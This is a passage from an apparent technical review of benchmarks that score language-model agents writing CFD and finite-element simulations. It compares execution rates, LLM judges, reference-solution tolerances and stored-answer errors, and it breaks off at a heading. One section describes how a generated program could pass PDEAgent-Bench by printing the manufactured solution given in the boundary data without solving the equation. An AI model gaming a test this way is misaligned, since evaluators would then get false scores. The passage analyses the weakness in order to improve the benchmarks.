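Execution rates have several advantages. A script can count completed runs without an expert or a reference solution, so adding a task to the benchmark takes little more work than writing a prompt. Two groups that apply the same rule to the same logs should get the same number. Since a case that crashes can't deliver the requested result, the execution rate is also an upper limit on any stricter success rate.

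Counting completed runs also helps distinguish between agents when tasks are hard. On ExtFoamBench, the benchmark of longer OpenFOAM workflows, Yin and colleagues found that three older agents completed 8, 13 and 27 of 100 tasks. None produced an acceptable result, so a score that counted only acceptable results would have ranked them equal.

On easier tasks, completion rates stop distinguishing between systems. Shi and Zhang ran four general-purpose coding agents on NL2FOAM, a set of 21 OpenFOAM cases in which a case counts as solved if it runs to convergence. Three of the agents solved all 21, but this doesn't show how many of the simulations were correct.

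Whether a run counts as complete also depends on the rule used to check it. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, a solver exited normally after 145 iterations because it had met a convergence rule copied from a tutorial, although the task asked for 500. This run would pass a check for a normal exit but fail a check for the prescribed end point, even if the solution had stopped changing. In another test, the calculation reached its prescribed end, but the completion check couldn't confirm it because the log lines that gave the time were indented.

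### Grades from people and language models

A person who looks at the results can notice faults that don't appear in a log. In *MetaOpenFOAM*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) graded each generated case from 0 to 4. A case gets 0 if it has no mesh, 1 if it has a mesh but the run fails, 2 if the run doesn't converge, and 3 if the run reaches its prescribed end time. Only a person can award a 4, for a case that also meets all the user's requirements, and only a 4 counts as a pass. The team adapted eight tasks from OpenFOAM's tutorials and tried each ten times, with up to 20 rounds of repair per attempt. The average pass rate was 85%. Four tasks passed every time, while the hardest, natural convection in a heated cavity, passed four times in ten.

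The requirements were short. One prompt asked for a turbulent cavity flow on a 15 × 15 grid and named the solver and the turbulence model. A case could meet those requirements and earn a 4 without anyone knowing how large the discretization error was on that grid.

Shi and Zhang's comparison of nine benchmark suites lists MetaOpenFOAM as scored by execution and a language-model judge, but in the original paper a person makes the final decision. The successor, *MetaOpenFOAM 2.0* (2025), adds post-processing tasks, extends the scale to 7 and does use a language model in scoring. For a 6, the model reviews the plots and extracted numbers for physical accuracy, numerical accuracy and agreement with the request, while a 7 still requires review by a person. In their own runs, Shi and Zhang replaced both the model's and the person's review with a convergence check. They also give the published result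 for the original eight tasks as 100%, but Chen and colleagues reported 85%. Every task passed at least four times in ten, so 100% may be the share of tasks solved at least once.

*SimBench* (Wang, Negrut and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model the main role in scoring. Its tasks use PyChrono, a simulator for machines, vehicles and deformable bodies, so it isn't a CFD benchmark, but it describes its judge in more detail. The 102 tasks are based on 34 physical systems, with three steps each. In one sequence, a model writes a script for an arm with one link, then changes the joint, then adds a second link. The judge marks each generated script according to a rubric, with access to an expert's script for the same task and the simulator's documentation.

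Wang and colleagues tuned the judge's prompts to match an expert's marks on a validation set. This gives the judge's marks some expert support, but agreement on examples used for tuning is weaker evidence than agreement on new ones. They also cite studies that found language-model judges biased or unreliable in some conditions.

They justify using a judge by arguing that pass/fail tests are too harsh for simulation scripts. A script that swaps the values of the time step and the solver's tolerance fails outright, even if hundreds of other lines are right, and the developer learns little about the cause. They add that good unit tests for complex physics are hard to write. Partial marks are useful for diagnosis and for training a model, but an engineer who needs a result can't use the script with the swapped values. A judge that reads code also can't directly measure the discretization error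 of the simulation the code produces.

A judge that looks at pictures can notice a missing obstacle or a flow in the wrong direction, but it may miss small numerical errors. If a plot divides the range of a field into 20 colour bands, each band covers 5% of the range, so the solver with the 1% coefficient error would produce almost the same picture as the correct one. Showing the judge simulations with known faults can reveal what it misses. *CFD Forge* (2026) describes an agent, AI CFD Scientist, whose developers tested its visual check on failures they had planted.

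Shi and Zhang also list ALL-FEM as scored by execution and a language-model judge. It generates finite-element code for the FEniCS library, and according to *PDE-Agents* (2026), its developers trained it on more than 1,000 verified scripts. Shi and Zhang mark it in their table as having no reference solutions, but their description mentions reference solutions for all 31 released cases. If these are complete, anyone could compare generated results with them numerically, in addition to using the judge's verdict. In their comparison of benchmarks, Shi and Zhang don't explain what the judge is given or whether anyone checked its verdicts against an expert's.

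### ChatCFD's two rates

*Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes rates for ChatCFD, another agent for OpenFOAM, of 82.1% for completing a run and 68.1% for "physical fidelity". Fidelity combines checks of the conditions, the physical models and the features of the flow. The evaluation covered 205 cases from OpenFOAM's tutorials and wiki, plus 110 altered versions.

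If both rates refer to all 315 cases, about 259 ran and 215 passed the fidelity checks. In that case, roughly one in six completed runs had a fault that execution alone didn't reveal. These checks should catch the frictionless plate and the missing turbulence model. They are less likely to catch a coarse mesh, because a simulation can show the expected vortex in about the right place and still give the wrong drag.

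Performance also depends heavily on the source of the cases. *PhyNiKCE* (2026) puts the accuracy of current agents, including ChatCFD, at about 30% on complex problems from the research literature. If that figure comes from ChatCFD's evaluation, it is based on only two literature cases, by Qu and colleagues' count.

### Three conditions in ExtFoamBench

Yin and colleagues built ExtFoamBench to measure the gap between runs that finish and results that an engineer could accept. It has ten families of problems, including air flow past an aerofoil and a car, supersonic jets, rising and collapsing bubbles, stirred tanks and pumps. Each family has one baseline task and nine variants, which differ along five axes:

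- operating and boundary conditions, such as the pressure behind a nozzle
- geometry and mesh
- physical models, including the turbulence model
- solver and numerical settings
- the procedure for carrying out the runs, such as stopping a calculation and restarting it

A change along one axis often requires others. A new turbulence model, for instance, needs different fields and different treatment at the walls.

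The evaluator scores the benchmark's three conditions separately and accepts a task only if it meets all three. The *execution* condition requires every prescribed step to finish, including meshing and post-processing. The evaluator treats missing evidence the same as a violation.

*Numerical soundness* is a list of checks on the mesh, the log and the final fields. The mesh must pass OpenFOAM's mesh checker. Temperature and density must not be negative, and the fraction of water in a cell must lie between 0 and 1, with a small allowance. Near the end of the run, the residuals must be below 0.001 or ten times the reference run's value, whichever is larger. Similar limits apply to the Courant number and the continuity error, which measures how much mass the calculation creates or loses.

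The evaluator compares the *quantity of interest*, the result the task asks for, with the value from a hidden reference simulation that the benchmark's makers ran. The mean flow speed in a stirred tank must be within 10% of the reference value. The drag coefficient of the baseline aerofoil must be within 5% or 0.0005, whichever is larger.

Yin and colleagues tested their own agent EasyFoam and three others on these tasks. They also applied the same kind of criteria to FoamBench, the older set of OpenFOAM tasks.

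| Benchmark and agent | Completed | Numerically sound | Quantity of interest met | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ExtFoamBench, 100 tasks** | | | | |
| EasyFoam | 72 | 62 | 7 | 6 |
| Foam-Agent | 27 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatCFD | 13 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **FoamBench, 126 tasks** | | | | |
| EasyFoam | 123 | 94 | 55 | 52 |
| Foam-Agent | 75 | 46 | 5 | 5 |
| ChatCFD | 44 | 41 | 21 | 21 |
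| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 | 29 | 7 | 6 |

On ExtFoamBench, EasyFoam completed 72 tasks, but 66 of the results were unacceptable. On FoamBench, Foam-Agent completed 31 more tasks than ChatCFD, but ChatCFD had about four times as many accepted results. A developer choosing between these two by execution rate would pick Foam-Agent, which produced wrong answers more often.

Most failures on ExtFoamBench came at the last condition, the quantity of interest. Of the 62 numerically sound results, 56 failed it, and in 51 of these the agent had extracted the required numbers but at least one was outside its tolerance. Few were close to passing. Doubling every adjustable tolerance raised the number of accepted tasks from 6 to 9, and halving them lowered it to 4. The other three agents had no accepted tasks at any of these tolerances.

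The comparison between agents needs some caution. All four used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and version 13 of OpenFOAM. According to Shi and Zhang, the three agents other than EasyFoam were built for different versions, which may explain some of the failed runs. The benchmark's makers also built EasyFoam, whose internal checks follow the same three conditions, although the agent never sees the reference results.

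EasyFoam works from written instructions, or "skills", for planning a case, building it and diagnosing failures. A second process proposes changes to these instructions after failed tasks and keeps those that help on separate tasks. On 57 tasks not used in this process, the revised skills raised the number of numerically sound results from 33 to 50 and the number accepted from 18 to 27. Under one revision, the agent checks how often the solver records its output. In a heated-fluid case, the flows of heat in and out appeared to differ by 1.6% when the agent used records taken every 50 seconds, but by only 0.6% with records taken every second. The larger figure came largely from sparse sampling, and an agent that trusted it might have changed a simulation that needed no change.

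To check the references, Yin and colleagues took one task from each family and reran the reference case unchanged, then with solver tolerances ten times tighter, and then with deliberately wrong physics. The evaluator accepted the original and both legitimate reruns in every family and rejected all ten wrong versions. However, the faults were large, including reversed gravity, ten times the correct viscosity and an aerofoil turned by 5°. An evaluator must at least reject faults like these, but the test doesn't show whether it would also reject a 10% error in the inlet speed.

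### Usable results for urban wind

A completed run can also be useless because nobody can reconstruct the reported number from the files, a problem Qu and colleagues study. City planners use wind simulations to judge, for example, whether pedestrians will be comfortable near a new building. Such studies often compare several runs that should differ in only one respect. In one task, the agent simulates the same flow over three surfaces of different roughness. If it also changes the inlet speed in one run, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of roughness.

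The benchmark, UrbanWind-AgentBench, contains 200 tasks with 367 simulation cases, but the published results cover 30 tasks with 56 cases. Each task specifies what may vary, what must stay fixed, the numerical limits and the files to deliver. A submission can earn up to 60 points for its structure, including readable files, a record of the commands, raw solver output and a note on the conclusions, and up to 40 for numerical checks. For most tasks, these checks include recalculating the reported result from the raw output and comparing it with a reference. Qu and colleagues call a result usable if it earns any numerical credit.

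A plain agent, a language model that runs commands and reads their output, scored at least 60 points on 28 of the 30 tasks, and exactly 60 on 22 of them. It earned numerical credit on 6 tasks. These figures don't give an exact failure rate for completed runs, because they count tasks and their deliverables, and the solver may not have finished every run in all 28.

Qu and colleagues then added a framework called WindPilot, which checks the agent's settings and files during the work and has a language model review the evidence before submission. The number of usable results rose to 17, and the mean score rose from 62.5 to 72.5. Each agent tried each task once. Treating the 30 tasks as a sample, the team calculated a 95% interval of 3.6 to 16.7 points for the gain in mean score. Giving the agent the task's requirements in the prompt and an isolated workspace brought no gain without the later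 checks.

One task, with three simulations of air over heated and unheated ground, shows what this definition catches and what it allows. The plain agent solved all three cases but left the velocity records for one of them out of its list of evidence. The scorer therefore couldn't recalculate the result and gave it 60 points, though the simulations may have been sound. In WindPilot's run, the automatic checks passed, but the reviewing model noticed that a heat-flow boundary condition at the ground contradicted the task, and the agent corrected it and reran all three cases. This is a good example of a language model finding an error in a finished simulation, but Qu and colleagues report how often the reviewer objected, not how often an engineer would have agreed.

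The corrected submission scored 85, with 60 points for structure and 25 numerical points (12 for raw evidence, 8 for matching arrays and 5 for the recalculated result). It therefore earned no points for agreement with the reference. The result was still usable by the study's definition because another person could recalculate it.

Of the 101 distinct errors that WindPilot's automatic checks found, 62 were missing or unreadable files and 15 were mismatches between the report and the raw data. Readers need good records to see where a number came from and check it, but good records don't reduce the numerical error.

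### Mesh studies, error estimates and measurements

Neither study requires an estimate of a result's numerical error before accepting it, as solution verification would. ExtFoamBench's soundness checks can catch a diverging calculation, a badly shaped mesh or a loss of mass, but they can't show whether the mesh is fine enough. On the heated rod with h = 1/4, the Jacobi iteration brings the relative residual below 0.001 after 20 sweeps, yet the value at the middle is 1.052, still 5.2% too high. The residual doesn't reflect this error because it measures only how well the program has solved the equations on that grid.

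The reference simulations have the same problem. Tightening the solver tolerances, as Yin and colleagues did, tests for some of the iteration error but not for error from the mesh, which stays the same. A reference for the rod computed with h = 1/4 would be 1.053, and an evaluator that allowed a 5% difference would reject the exact answer, 1, because it is 5.04% lower. A grid study of each reference would show whether the tolerance is larger than the reference's error.

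Some ExtFoamBench tasks involve several meshes, including the gas-flow problem at three resolutions and two rising-bubble variants with finer meshes. These tasks test whether an agent can carry out a mesh study, but the acceptance rule for the other tasks doesn't require one. UrbanWind-AgentBench likewise includes tasks on the grid convergence index and a family of tasks on numerical verification, but among the 30 tasks with published results, the only meshing task checks the quality of a single mesh.

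Some agent developers have gone further than the benchmarks. *AI CFD Scientist* includes a mesh-independence check, which tests whether the result still depends on the mesh, and *CFD Forge* lets a separate validator control the mesh refinement. The extra runs take a lot of computing time in three dimensions, which is a fair reason not to require them for every task in a large benchmark. That reason is weaker for the reference solutions, which the benchmark makers have to compute only once.

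Neither study performs validation, because neither scores a result against measurements. The criteria Shi and Zhang list for their nine suites don't include measurements either. Qu and colleagues' references are OpenFOAM simulations, apart from one mesh check, and the "observations" supplied with some tasks are synthetic. They describe comparison with real observations as a separate step that their scoring can complement. They classify 20 of the 200 tasks as physical validation, but none of these is in the evaluated set.

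Measurements would be the wrong standard for the agent in many ExtFoamBench tasks. In one family, which simulates flow along a wall, seven of the nine variants change the turbulence model. Each variant has its own reference, so the agent passes by reproducing the model it was told to use, including that model's errors. Measurements would be relevant if a task described only the physical situation and let the agent choose the model. Some of the problems have suitable data. Engineers have tested ExtFoamBench's aerofoil, the NACA 0012, in wind tunnels for decades. The Architectural Institute of Japan publishes comparison data for single buildings and groups of buildings, and Qu and colleagues list these data as an optional source.

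## What passes when a generated solver's output is compared with a reference solution?

FEM-Bench, PDEAgent-Bench and CodePDE check more than whether a program finishes. Each stores an answer to every task and measures how far the program's output is from it. FEM-Bench compares a generated function with a reference function that uses the same method. PDEAgent-Bench usually compares a solution with an exact one and sets a separate error limit for each problem. CodePDE compares the output with existing datasets and has no pass mark. These choices affect which wrong programs pass and which sound ones fail.

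### Matching a reference function

In FEM-Bench's coding tasks, the model receives a function's name, arguments and detailed description, and writes the function. The evaluator runs it on a fixed set of inputs and compares the outputs with those of the reference function. Each task passes or fails as a whole. The 33 tasks match a first graduate course in the subject and range from the stiffness matrix of one element to a complete buckling analysis. Some come in versions with more or fewer ready-made helper functions, which helps show whether a model failed on one component or on putting the components together.

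Mohammadzadeh and colleagues gave each model five attempts per task. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote a passing function on at least one attempt for 30 of the 33 tasks, and on all five attempts for 26 of them.

When a task prescribes the method and the mesh, a correct submission has the same discretization error as the reference function, so the comparison cancels that error. This makes small faults much easier to see. On the heated rod, the solver with the 1% coefficient fault differs from a reference program on the same grid by 0.99%, whatever the grid spacing, so any tolerance well below 1% would expose it.

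The drawback is that the model can't choose a better method. On the rod with h = 1/10, a program that used a more accurate difference formula would return almost exactly 1 at the middle. A strict comparison would reject that value because it is 0.8% away from the reference program's output. This hardly matters for a stiffness matrix, because the task asks for one particular matrix. Whether the comparison catches an error also depends on the inputs. The swapped beam matrix described earlier would match the reference on every beam whose two second moments are equal.

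### A separate limit for each problem

A submission to *PDEAgent-Bench* may use any mesh and any type of element, so even a correct one will differ from the stored answer by some discretization error. The benchmark therefore needs an error tolerance. For 536 of its 645 problems, the stored answer is a manufactured solution evaluated at the output points. The other 109 have no known exact solution, so their stored answers come from simulations on a finer mesh.

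For each problem, the benchmark's developers also ran a calibration solver, a well-configured calculation separate from the stored answer. Its relative error, e_base, sets the limit for submissions:

limit = max(10 × e_base, 10⁻⁶).

The factor of 10 allows for a coarser mesh or a simpler element. A submission must also finish within three times the calibration solver's running time.

If the calibration solver for the rod used h = 1/20, its error would be 0.206% and the limit would be 2.06%, so the faulty solver would pass on all three grids from the earlier example. Most of the benchmark's limits are much tighter, with a median of 0.23% and a 95th percentile of 0.48%, so a solution that is 1% wrong fails on at least 95% of the problems. But each submission sets its own mesh, and on a coarse mesh the faulty solver's error can be much smaller than 1%.

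| Limit on the relative error | Grids on which the correct solver passes | Grids on which the faulty solver passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.06% (calibrated with h = 1/20) | 1/10, 1/20, 1/40 | 1/10, 1/20, 1/40 |
| 0.51% (calibrated with h = 1/40) | 1/20, 1/40 | 1/10 |
| 0.23% (the benchmark's median) | 1/20, 1/40 | 1/10 |
| 0.13% (calibrated with h = 1/80) | 1/40 | none |

At the median limit, the faulty solver passes with h = 1/10 and fails on finer grids. The evaluator wouldn't detect this because it doesn't require a second mesh. The solver passes because the coding error and the discretization error nearly cancel, which is probably rare in a single attempt. An agent that receives its error after each attempt and adjusts the mesh could find such a cancellation more often.

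The smallest and largest limits are harder to defend. For 155 problems, ten times the calibration error would be below 10⁻⁶, so the limit is set to that minimum. *PDEAgent-Bench* reports a largest calibration error of 4.9%, which makes the limit 49%, so a solution with every value 48% too low would pass. The benchmark's developers say that such cases are rare, that they kept them because the problems are hard, and that a future version may cap the limit.

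The published figures for these extremes are inconsistent. In one breakdown, the largest calibration error for the Burgers equation is 2.8%, and all 43 Burgers problems have manufactured solutions. In another, the largest error for any manufactured solution is 0.47%. The figure of 4.9% is also hard to reconcile with a check on the problems without exact solutions. In that check, an intermediate simulation differed from the calibration run by at most 1.9% and from the reference by at most 0.86%, so the calibration run and the reference can't be more than about 2.8% apart. The limits for the loosest cases are best looked up in the released data.

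### What the comparison adds to a completed run

The table shows the share of problems on which each system's first attempt ran, was accurate enough and met the time limit. All 645 problems are available for DOLFINx, 510 for Firedrake and 313 for deal.II. The last three rows show agents that use GPT-5.4, including one built from the CodePDE framework.

| System | DOLFINx | Firedrake | deal.II |
|---|---|---|---|
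| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1% | 32.4% | 32.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 47.8% | 45.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 23.4% | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| CodePDE | 44.7% | 25.3% | 24.6% |
| OpenHands | 43.6% | 28.8% | 16.6% |
| Mini-SWE | 3.7% | 12.9% | 0% |

Most failures were programs that crashed or returned output in the wrong format, but some programs ran and missed the accuracy limit. Gemini's Firedrake programs did this on 40.2% of the problems, more than they passed. These programs would have counted as successes in an execution rate.

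With deal.II, a C++ library, Gemini met the accuracy limit but not the time limit on 35.1% of the problems. Together with its passes, this means it produced a sufficiently accurate solution on 67.4% of them, about twice its final pass rate. For Opus the corresponding figures are 52.4% and 28.1%. The final pass rate therefore understates how often these models solve the equation correctly.

*PDEAgent-Bench* tests how much its results depend on the accuracy and time multipliers. The three strongest systems on DOLFINx kept the same order at accuracy multipliers of 2, 5, 10, 50 and 100, while pass rates rose gradually. Changing the time multiplier from 1 to 5 moved each system's pass rate by at most four percentage points. These results support using the benchmark to compare models on DOLFINx. They don't support any particular limit as a test of correctness, because a ranking can stay the same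 while more wrong solutions pass for every system. They also don't cover deal.II, where the time limit accounts for far more failures.

CodePDE's results show even more clearly that a high execution rate doesn't mean the programs are accurate. One of its five equations describes Darcy flow, the slow seepage of a fluid through a porous material. Li and colleagues report that 31 of the 32 Darcy programs by Claude 3.5 Haiku ran after debugging, but the best of them had a relative error of 1.00, the same as a program that returns zeros everywhere. The best program had an error below 0.5% for ten of the 16 models and 68% or more for the other six, so even a loose tolerance would separate the two groups.

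Comparison with a stored answer also needs no human or AI judge. The single-attempt experiments in *PDEAgent-Bench* covered 11,744 generated programs, and the evaluator could apply the same rule to each one. The rule doesn't depend on how a program works. On the Burgers equation, the models tested by Li and colleagues wrote finite-difference, finite-volume and spectral solvers (spectral methods represent the solution as a sum of waves) with several kinds of time stepping. The same error measure applied to all of them, whereas an order test would have required a different expected order for each method.

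### Faults that leave the score unchanged

A solver can pass with an error that the test inputs don't expose. CodePDE's task for the compressible Navier–Stokes equations uses two viscosities, the shear viscosity η and the bulk viscosity ζ. In one dimension they enter only through the combination ζ + 4η/3. The prompt includes an instruction to tailor the code to η = ζ = 0.1, so a program that swapped the two would still give the right answer on every benchmark input. If someone later used it with η = 0.1 and ζ = 0, the effective viscosity would be 0.1 instead of 0.133, which is 25% too low. Similarly, the advection prompt fixes the wave speed at 0.1, so a program could ignore its speed argument and still pass.

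The output that a benchmark requests can also hide a fault. In an elasticity problem that *PDEAgent-Bench* describes in detail, the solver returns only the size of the displacement at each point, so a mistake that reversed the direction of every displacement would not change the score.

Averaging over the grid makes local errors small. The relative L2 error adds up squared differences over all output points, so on a 100 × 100 grid with a roughly uniform field, a 20% error at a single point contributes only 0.2%. That is below the median limit. For a temperature field it may not matter, but engineers often run a simulation to find one extreme value, such as the peak stress next to a hole. CodePDE averages once more, over 100 instances per equation:

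nRMSE = (1/100) Σ ‖u − û‖ / ‖u‖,

where u is the stored solution, û is the computed one and the sum runs over the instances. A score of 0.01 could mean an error of 1% in every instance, or an error of 100% in one and none in the rest.

A lower-order method passes whenever its mesh is fine enough. In the earlier example of an insulated rod, a first-order formula at one end reduced the whole solution to first order. The solution's relative L2 error is about equal to h, so about 440 intervals would bring it below 0.23%. A computer solves a one-dimensional problem of that size almost instantly. The program would fail an order test, but its answer to this problem would be accurate enough, and the benchmark is right to accept it if only the answer matters. In two or three dimensions, the extra mesh points take much more computing time, and some of these programs would exceed the time limit.

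### Passing without solving the equation

With a manufactured solution, the problem statement can give the answer away. For the rod, the heating is π² sin(πx) and both ends are at zero. Anyone who has seen a few such exercises can guess that the temperature is sin(πx) and write a program that prints this formula without solving the equation.

*PDEAgent-Bench* keeps the manufactured solution, the calibration settings and the limits out of the prompt. According to the paper, the model receives only the data that define the problem. But the boundary data come from the manufactured solution, and in all four of the paper's worked cases the prompt contains them as a formula identical to the solution. In one, the model has to solve the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves, on a disc. The specification prescribes

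exp(−(x − 0.5)² − (y − 0.5)²)

on the edge of the disc, and the same expression is the exact solution inside. A program that evaluated it at every output point would have practically no error and would finish in a fraction of a second. The paper doesn't describe a check for this. Its evaluator looks at the output files, the running time and optional information that the program reports about itself.

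There is no sign that the models did this in the four worked cases, where Gemini's programs built meshes and computed finite-element solutions. The paper doesn't estimate how often it happened elsewhere. Reporting pass rates separately for the 109 problems that have no formula to copy could help show this. So could calling each program again with a different source and different boundary values, since the interface already passes the problem specification as an argument. CodePDE is much less exposed to this problem because its programs receive a batch of initial states as lists of numbers.

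A solver can legitimately use an exact solution. For the advection equation, in which a wave moves at constant speed without changing shape, shifting the initial state gives the exact answer for any initial state. The program that prints sin(πx), by contrast, is correct for only one heating pattern.

### Sound solvers that fail

Three of the four worked cases in *PDEAgent-Bench* are failures, and none of the three solutions looks wrong by ordinary engineering standards.

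| Problem | Relative error | Error limit | Running time | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz equation, square with a hole | 0.00013% | 0.0001% | 1.3 s | 28.1 s |
| Convection and diffusion, periodic square | 0.099% | 0.090% | 2.1 s | 31.2 s |
| Elasticity, quarter of a disc | 0.000017% | 0.00059% | 7.5 s | 4.8 s |

The elasticity program was 35 times as accurate as it needed to be but failed because it took too long. It would probably have passed with a coarser mesh. The Helmholtz program missed the limit by three parts in ten million.

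Such strict limits follow from the calibration rule. On a smooth problem, a calibration solver with a fine mesh and higher-order elements can have a tiny error, so a limit of ten times that error is also tiny. The second-order solver for the rod has an error of about 0.82h², so it would need about 900 intervals to get below 10⁻⁶. Depending on the calibration solver's accuracy, a correct program with simple elements may therefore fail one problem while a poor program passes another. A fixed limit based on the intended use, such as 0.1% for every temperature field, would avoid this, although some problems would then be too easy and others would require too much computation.

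### Errors in the stored answers

Unlike a manufactured solution, which is exact, a computed reference has its own error. *PDEAgent-Bench* checks its 109 computed references by solving each problem at three levels of refinement. The developers kept a problem only if the solution changed less from the second level to the third than from the first to the second, and if the calibration run was within 5% of the finest solution. Typically the second change was 0.22 times the first, close to the 0.25 that a second-order method gives when the spacing is halved.

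This is a form of solution verification, and it is more careful than the checks in many benchmarks. It still can't detect a coding mistake that affects all three levels, such as the rod's faulty coefficient.

Li and colleagues took their data from an earlier paper on neural solvers and from PDEBench, a public collection that Takamoto and colleagues released in 2022 for training and testing neural networks. They also wrote or adapted a conventional solver for each equation as a reference. For advection, this solver uses the exact solution, which is the shifted initial state, and its error against the stored data is 0.00103. After refinement, ten of the 16 models had a best program with an error of 0.000974, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.000824, so all these programs score as more accurate than the exact solution.

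The difference probably arises because the stored data themselves have an error of about 0.1%. This is an inference from the scores, and the conventional solver may also contribute. That solver has the initial state only at grid points, so it has to interpolate whenever the wave has not moved a whole number of grid spacings. Comparing only at times when no interpolation is needed could separate the two sources of error. On a grid of 1,000 points, for example, a wave with a speed of 0.1 has moved exactly 200 spacings at t = 2.

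In the rod example, an error in the reference solution can reverse the ranking. If the stored answer came from the correct solver with h = 1/20, it would be 1.00206 at the middle. A program using the same method and grid would have a measured error of zero. A program with h = 1/40, which is four times as accurate, would have a measured error of 0.15%, and the exact solution would come last with 0.21%.

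Suppose two programs are at distances a and b from the stored data, with a smaller than b, and the data are at distance d from the exact solution. The first program's true error is at most a + d, and the second's is at least b − d, so the ranking is certain to be correct only if d is less than (b − a)/2. For the advection scores of 0.000974 and 0.00103, the data would have to be accurate to 0.003%.

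The same condition applies to the Burgers equation, where Gemini 2.0 Flash's program has an error of 0.000106 and the conventional solver has an error of 0.000355. Li and colleagues call this a 70% improvement in accuracy. The program is certain to be more accurate if the stored data are accurate to about 0.012%. If the data are less accurate than that, the program may be closer to them without being closer to the true solution.

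On Darcy flow, the conventional solver has an error of 0.00480, and the ten models with a good first-stage program have errors between 0.00480 and 0.00492. The errors could be this close because the programs are all more accurate than the data, so that most of the error comes from the data. The programs could also be using the same standard difference formula on the same grid and so share its discretization error. Running them on a finer internal grid would distinguish the two explanations, because an error that comes from the data would stay the same.

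### The reaction–diffusion scores

The reaction–diffusion equation in CodePDE is

∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x² + ρu(1 − u),

with ν = 0.5 and ρ = 1. The first term on the right spreads u out, and the second makes it grow towards 1. The conventional solver has an error of 0.0023 against the stored data. Six of the 16 models had a best first-stage program with an error between 0.218 and 0.220, and PyPDE, an established Python package for such equations, had an error of 0.221. Another established package, Dedalus, had an error of 0.052.

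Li and colleagues compared the code and found that the generated programs usually approximate the reaction term numerically, while their own solver uses its exact solution. This difference seems too small to account for an error of 22%. Without diffusion, a value that starts at 0.1 follows u = 1/(1 + 9e⁻ᵗ) and reaches 0.232 at t = 1. Euler's method, the simplest time-stepping method, gets within 0.3% of this with 100 steps. Even a single step across the whole interval gives 0.19, an error of 18%. A program that also handles the diffusion term explicitly needs far more than 100 steps just to remain stable.

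Something else must therefore contribute. The generated programs and PyPDE may share a fault or an unsuitable setting, or the stored data may follow a slightly different problem from the one in the prompt, and the conventional solver reproduces that difference. FNO, a neural network trained on data of this kind, had an error of only 0.0014, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because a network can learn the data's peculiarities along with the physics.

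One verification test would set the initial state to 0.1 everywhere, so that diffusion has no effect and every correct solver must return 0.232 at t = 1. Running PyPDE, the conventional solver and a few generated programs on this problem would show which of them handle the reaction term as stated. A second test with ρ = 0 would isolate diffusion.

### Selecting programs with the help of the answers

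Most of CodePDE's published scores belong to the best of many programs. Each model wrote 32 solvers per equation, with up to four rounds of debugging, and Li and colleagues reported the one with the lowest nRMSE. For refinement, each model received the code and nRMSE of the five most accurate programs from this stage and wrote 12 revised versions, and Li and colleagues again reported the best. The ten identical scores on advection are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI's o3 had already written a program with that score in the first stage and other models may have started from it.

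The main text describes a single sample of 100 instances per equation. If the same instances were used both to select programs and to report their errors, the reported errors are somewhat too low, because selection favors programs that happen to do well on those instances. The effect is probably small, since there were only 32 candidates and a solver that is accurate on 100 initial states will usually be about as accurate on another 100 of the same kind.

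A more serious limitation is that someone who needs a new solver usually has no reference solution for choosing among candidate programs. In an experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, selecting the best of 32 programs for each equation gave a geometric mean of 0.0052 across the model's five errors. Without that selection, the mean was 0.087, about 17 times as large. On Darcy flow, the error rose from 0.0048 to 0.61. The model could write an accurate solver, but a user would have had to identify it among many inaccurate ones.

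The repair experiment in *PDEAgent-Bench* relies less on the reference solution. GPT-5.4 had up to three attempts at each problem and received feedback after every failure. Its pass rate rose from 46.0% to 59.8% with DOLFINx, from 38.0% to 43.7% with Firedrake and from 19.2% to 26.8% with deal.II. After a crash, the feedback contained the error message, which any user would see. If the program ran but was inaccurate, the feedback could include its relative error, which only someone with the reference solution could calculate. The paper attributes the gains mainly to fixing crashes.

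Without a reference solution, a user might run several generated programs and trust the answer most of them agree on. This could easily go wrong on CodePDE's reaction–diffusion equation. If the programs from the six models with errors near 0.22 produced the same solution, as their scores suggest, they would outnumber the more accurate programs, and a check against PyPDE would seem to confirm their answer. Li and colleagues mention another possible criterion, a convergence test, which doesn't need a reference solution.

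## What passes when a simulation setup is compared with a reference simulation or a single target value?

When a language model sets up a case in OpenFOAM or COMSOL, the likely faults are in setting up the case and extracting results, because the package supplies the solver. FoamBench, the OpenFOAM part of CFDLLMBench, compares whole fields with a reference simulation. FEABench compares one number from COMSOL with a target value.

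### How FoamBench scores a field

The 110 basic cases come from 11 OpenFOAM tutorials, including a cavity with a moving lid, a dam break and supersonic flow over a step. Somasekharan and colleagues made ten variants of each by changing quantities such as the inlet velocity, the viscosity or a wall temperature. Experts wrote the prompts from the case files. The prompt for the step gives the solver, the inlet conditions, the time step and the final time. It leaves out the dimensions because the agent can look them up in the tutorial.

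Experts built the 16 advanced cases by hand, and these require a different turbulence model, a changed domain or a new obstacle. One prompt describes turbulent flow past a diamond-shaped obstacle in a domain 15 units long and 5 high, with an inlet speed of 1 m/s and a final time of 5 s. Because a mesh is hard to specify in words, the only mesh requirements are refinement near the diamond and no more than 10,000 cells, so two competent engineers would produce different meshes from this prompt.

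The evaluator measures how closely the generated folders and files resemble the reference files, using ROUGE, a measure of overlapping text. These scores don't affect success, which depends on whether the case runs and on the normalized mean squared error (NMSE) at the final time:

NMSE = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σyᵢ²,

where y is the reference field and ŷ is the generated one. A case scores 1 if the NMSE is at most 10%, 0.5 if it is at most 30%, and 0 otherwise. It succeeds if it runs and scores 1.

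The formula needs values of both fields at the same points. For the Python scripts in CFDCodeBench, the evaluator interpolates when two arrays have different shapes. Somasekharan and colleagues say FoamBench uses the same approach, but they don't explain how it matches values from two OpenFOAM meshes. This matters most near an obstacle, where a point may lie in the fluid on one mesh and inside the solid on the other.

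### A tolerance of 32%

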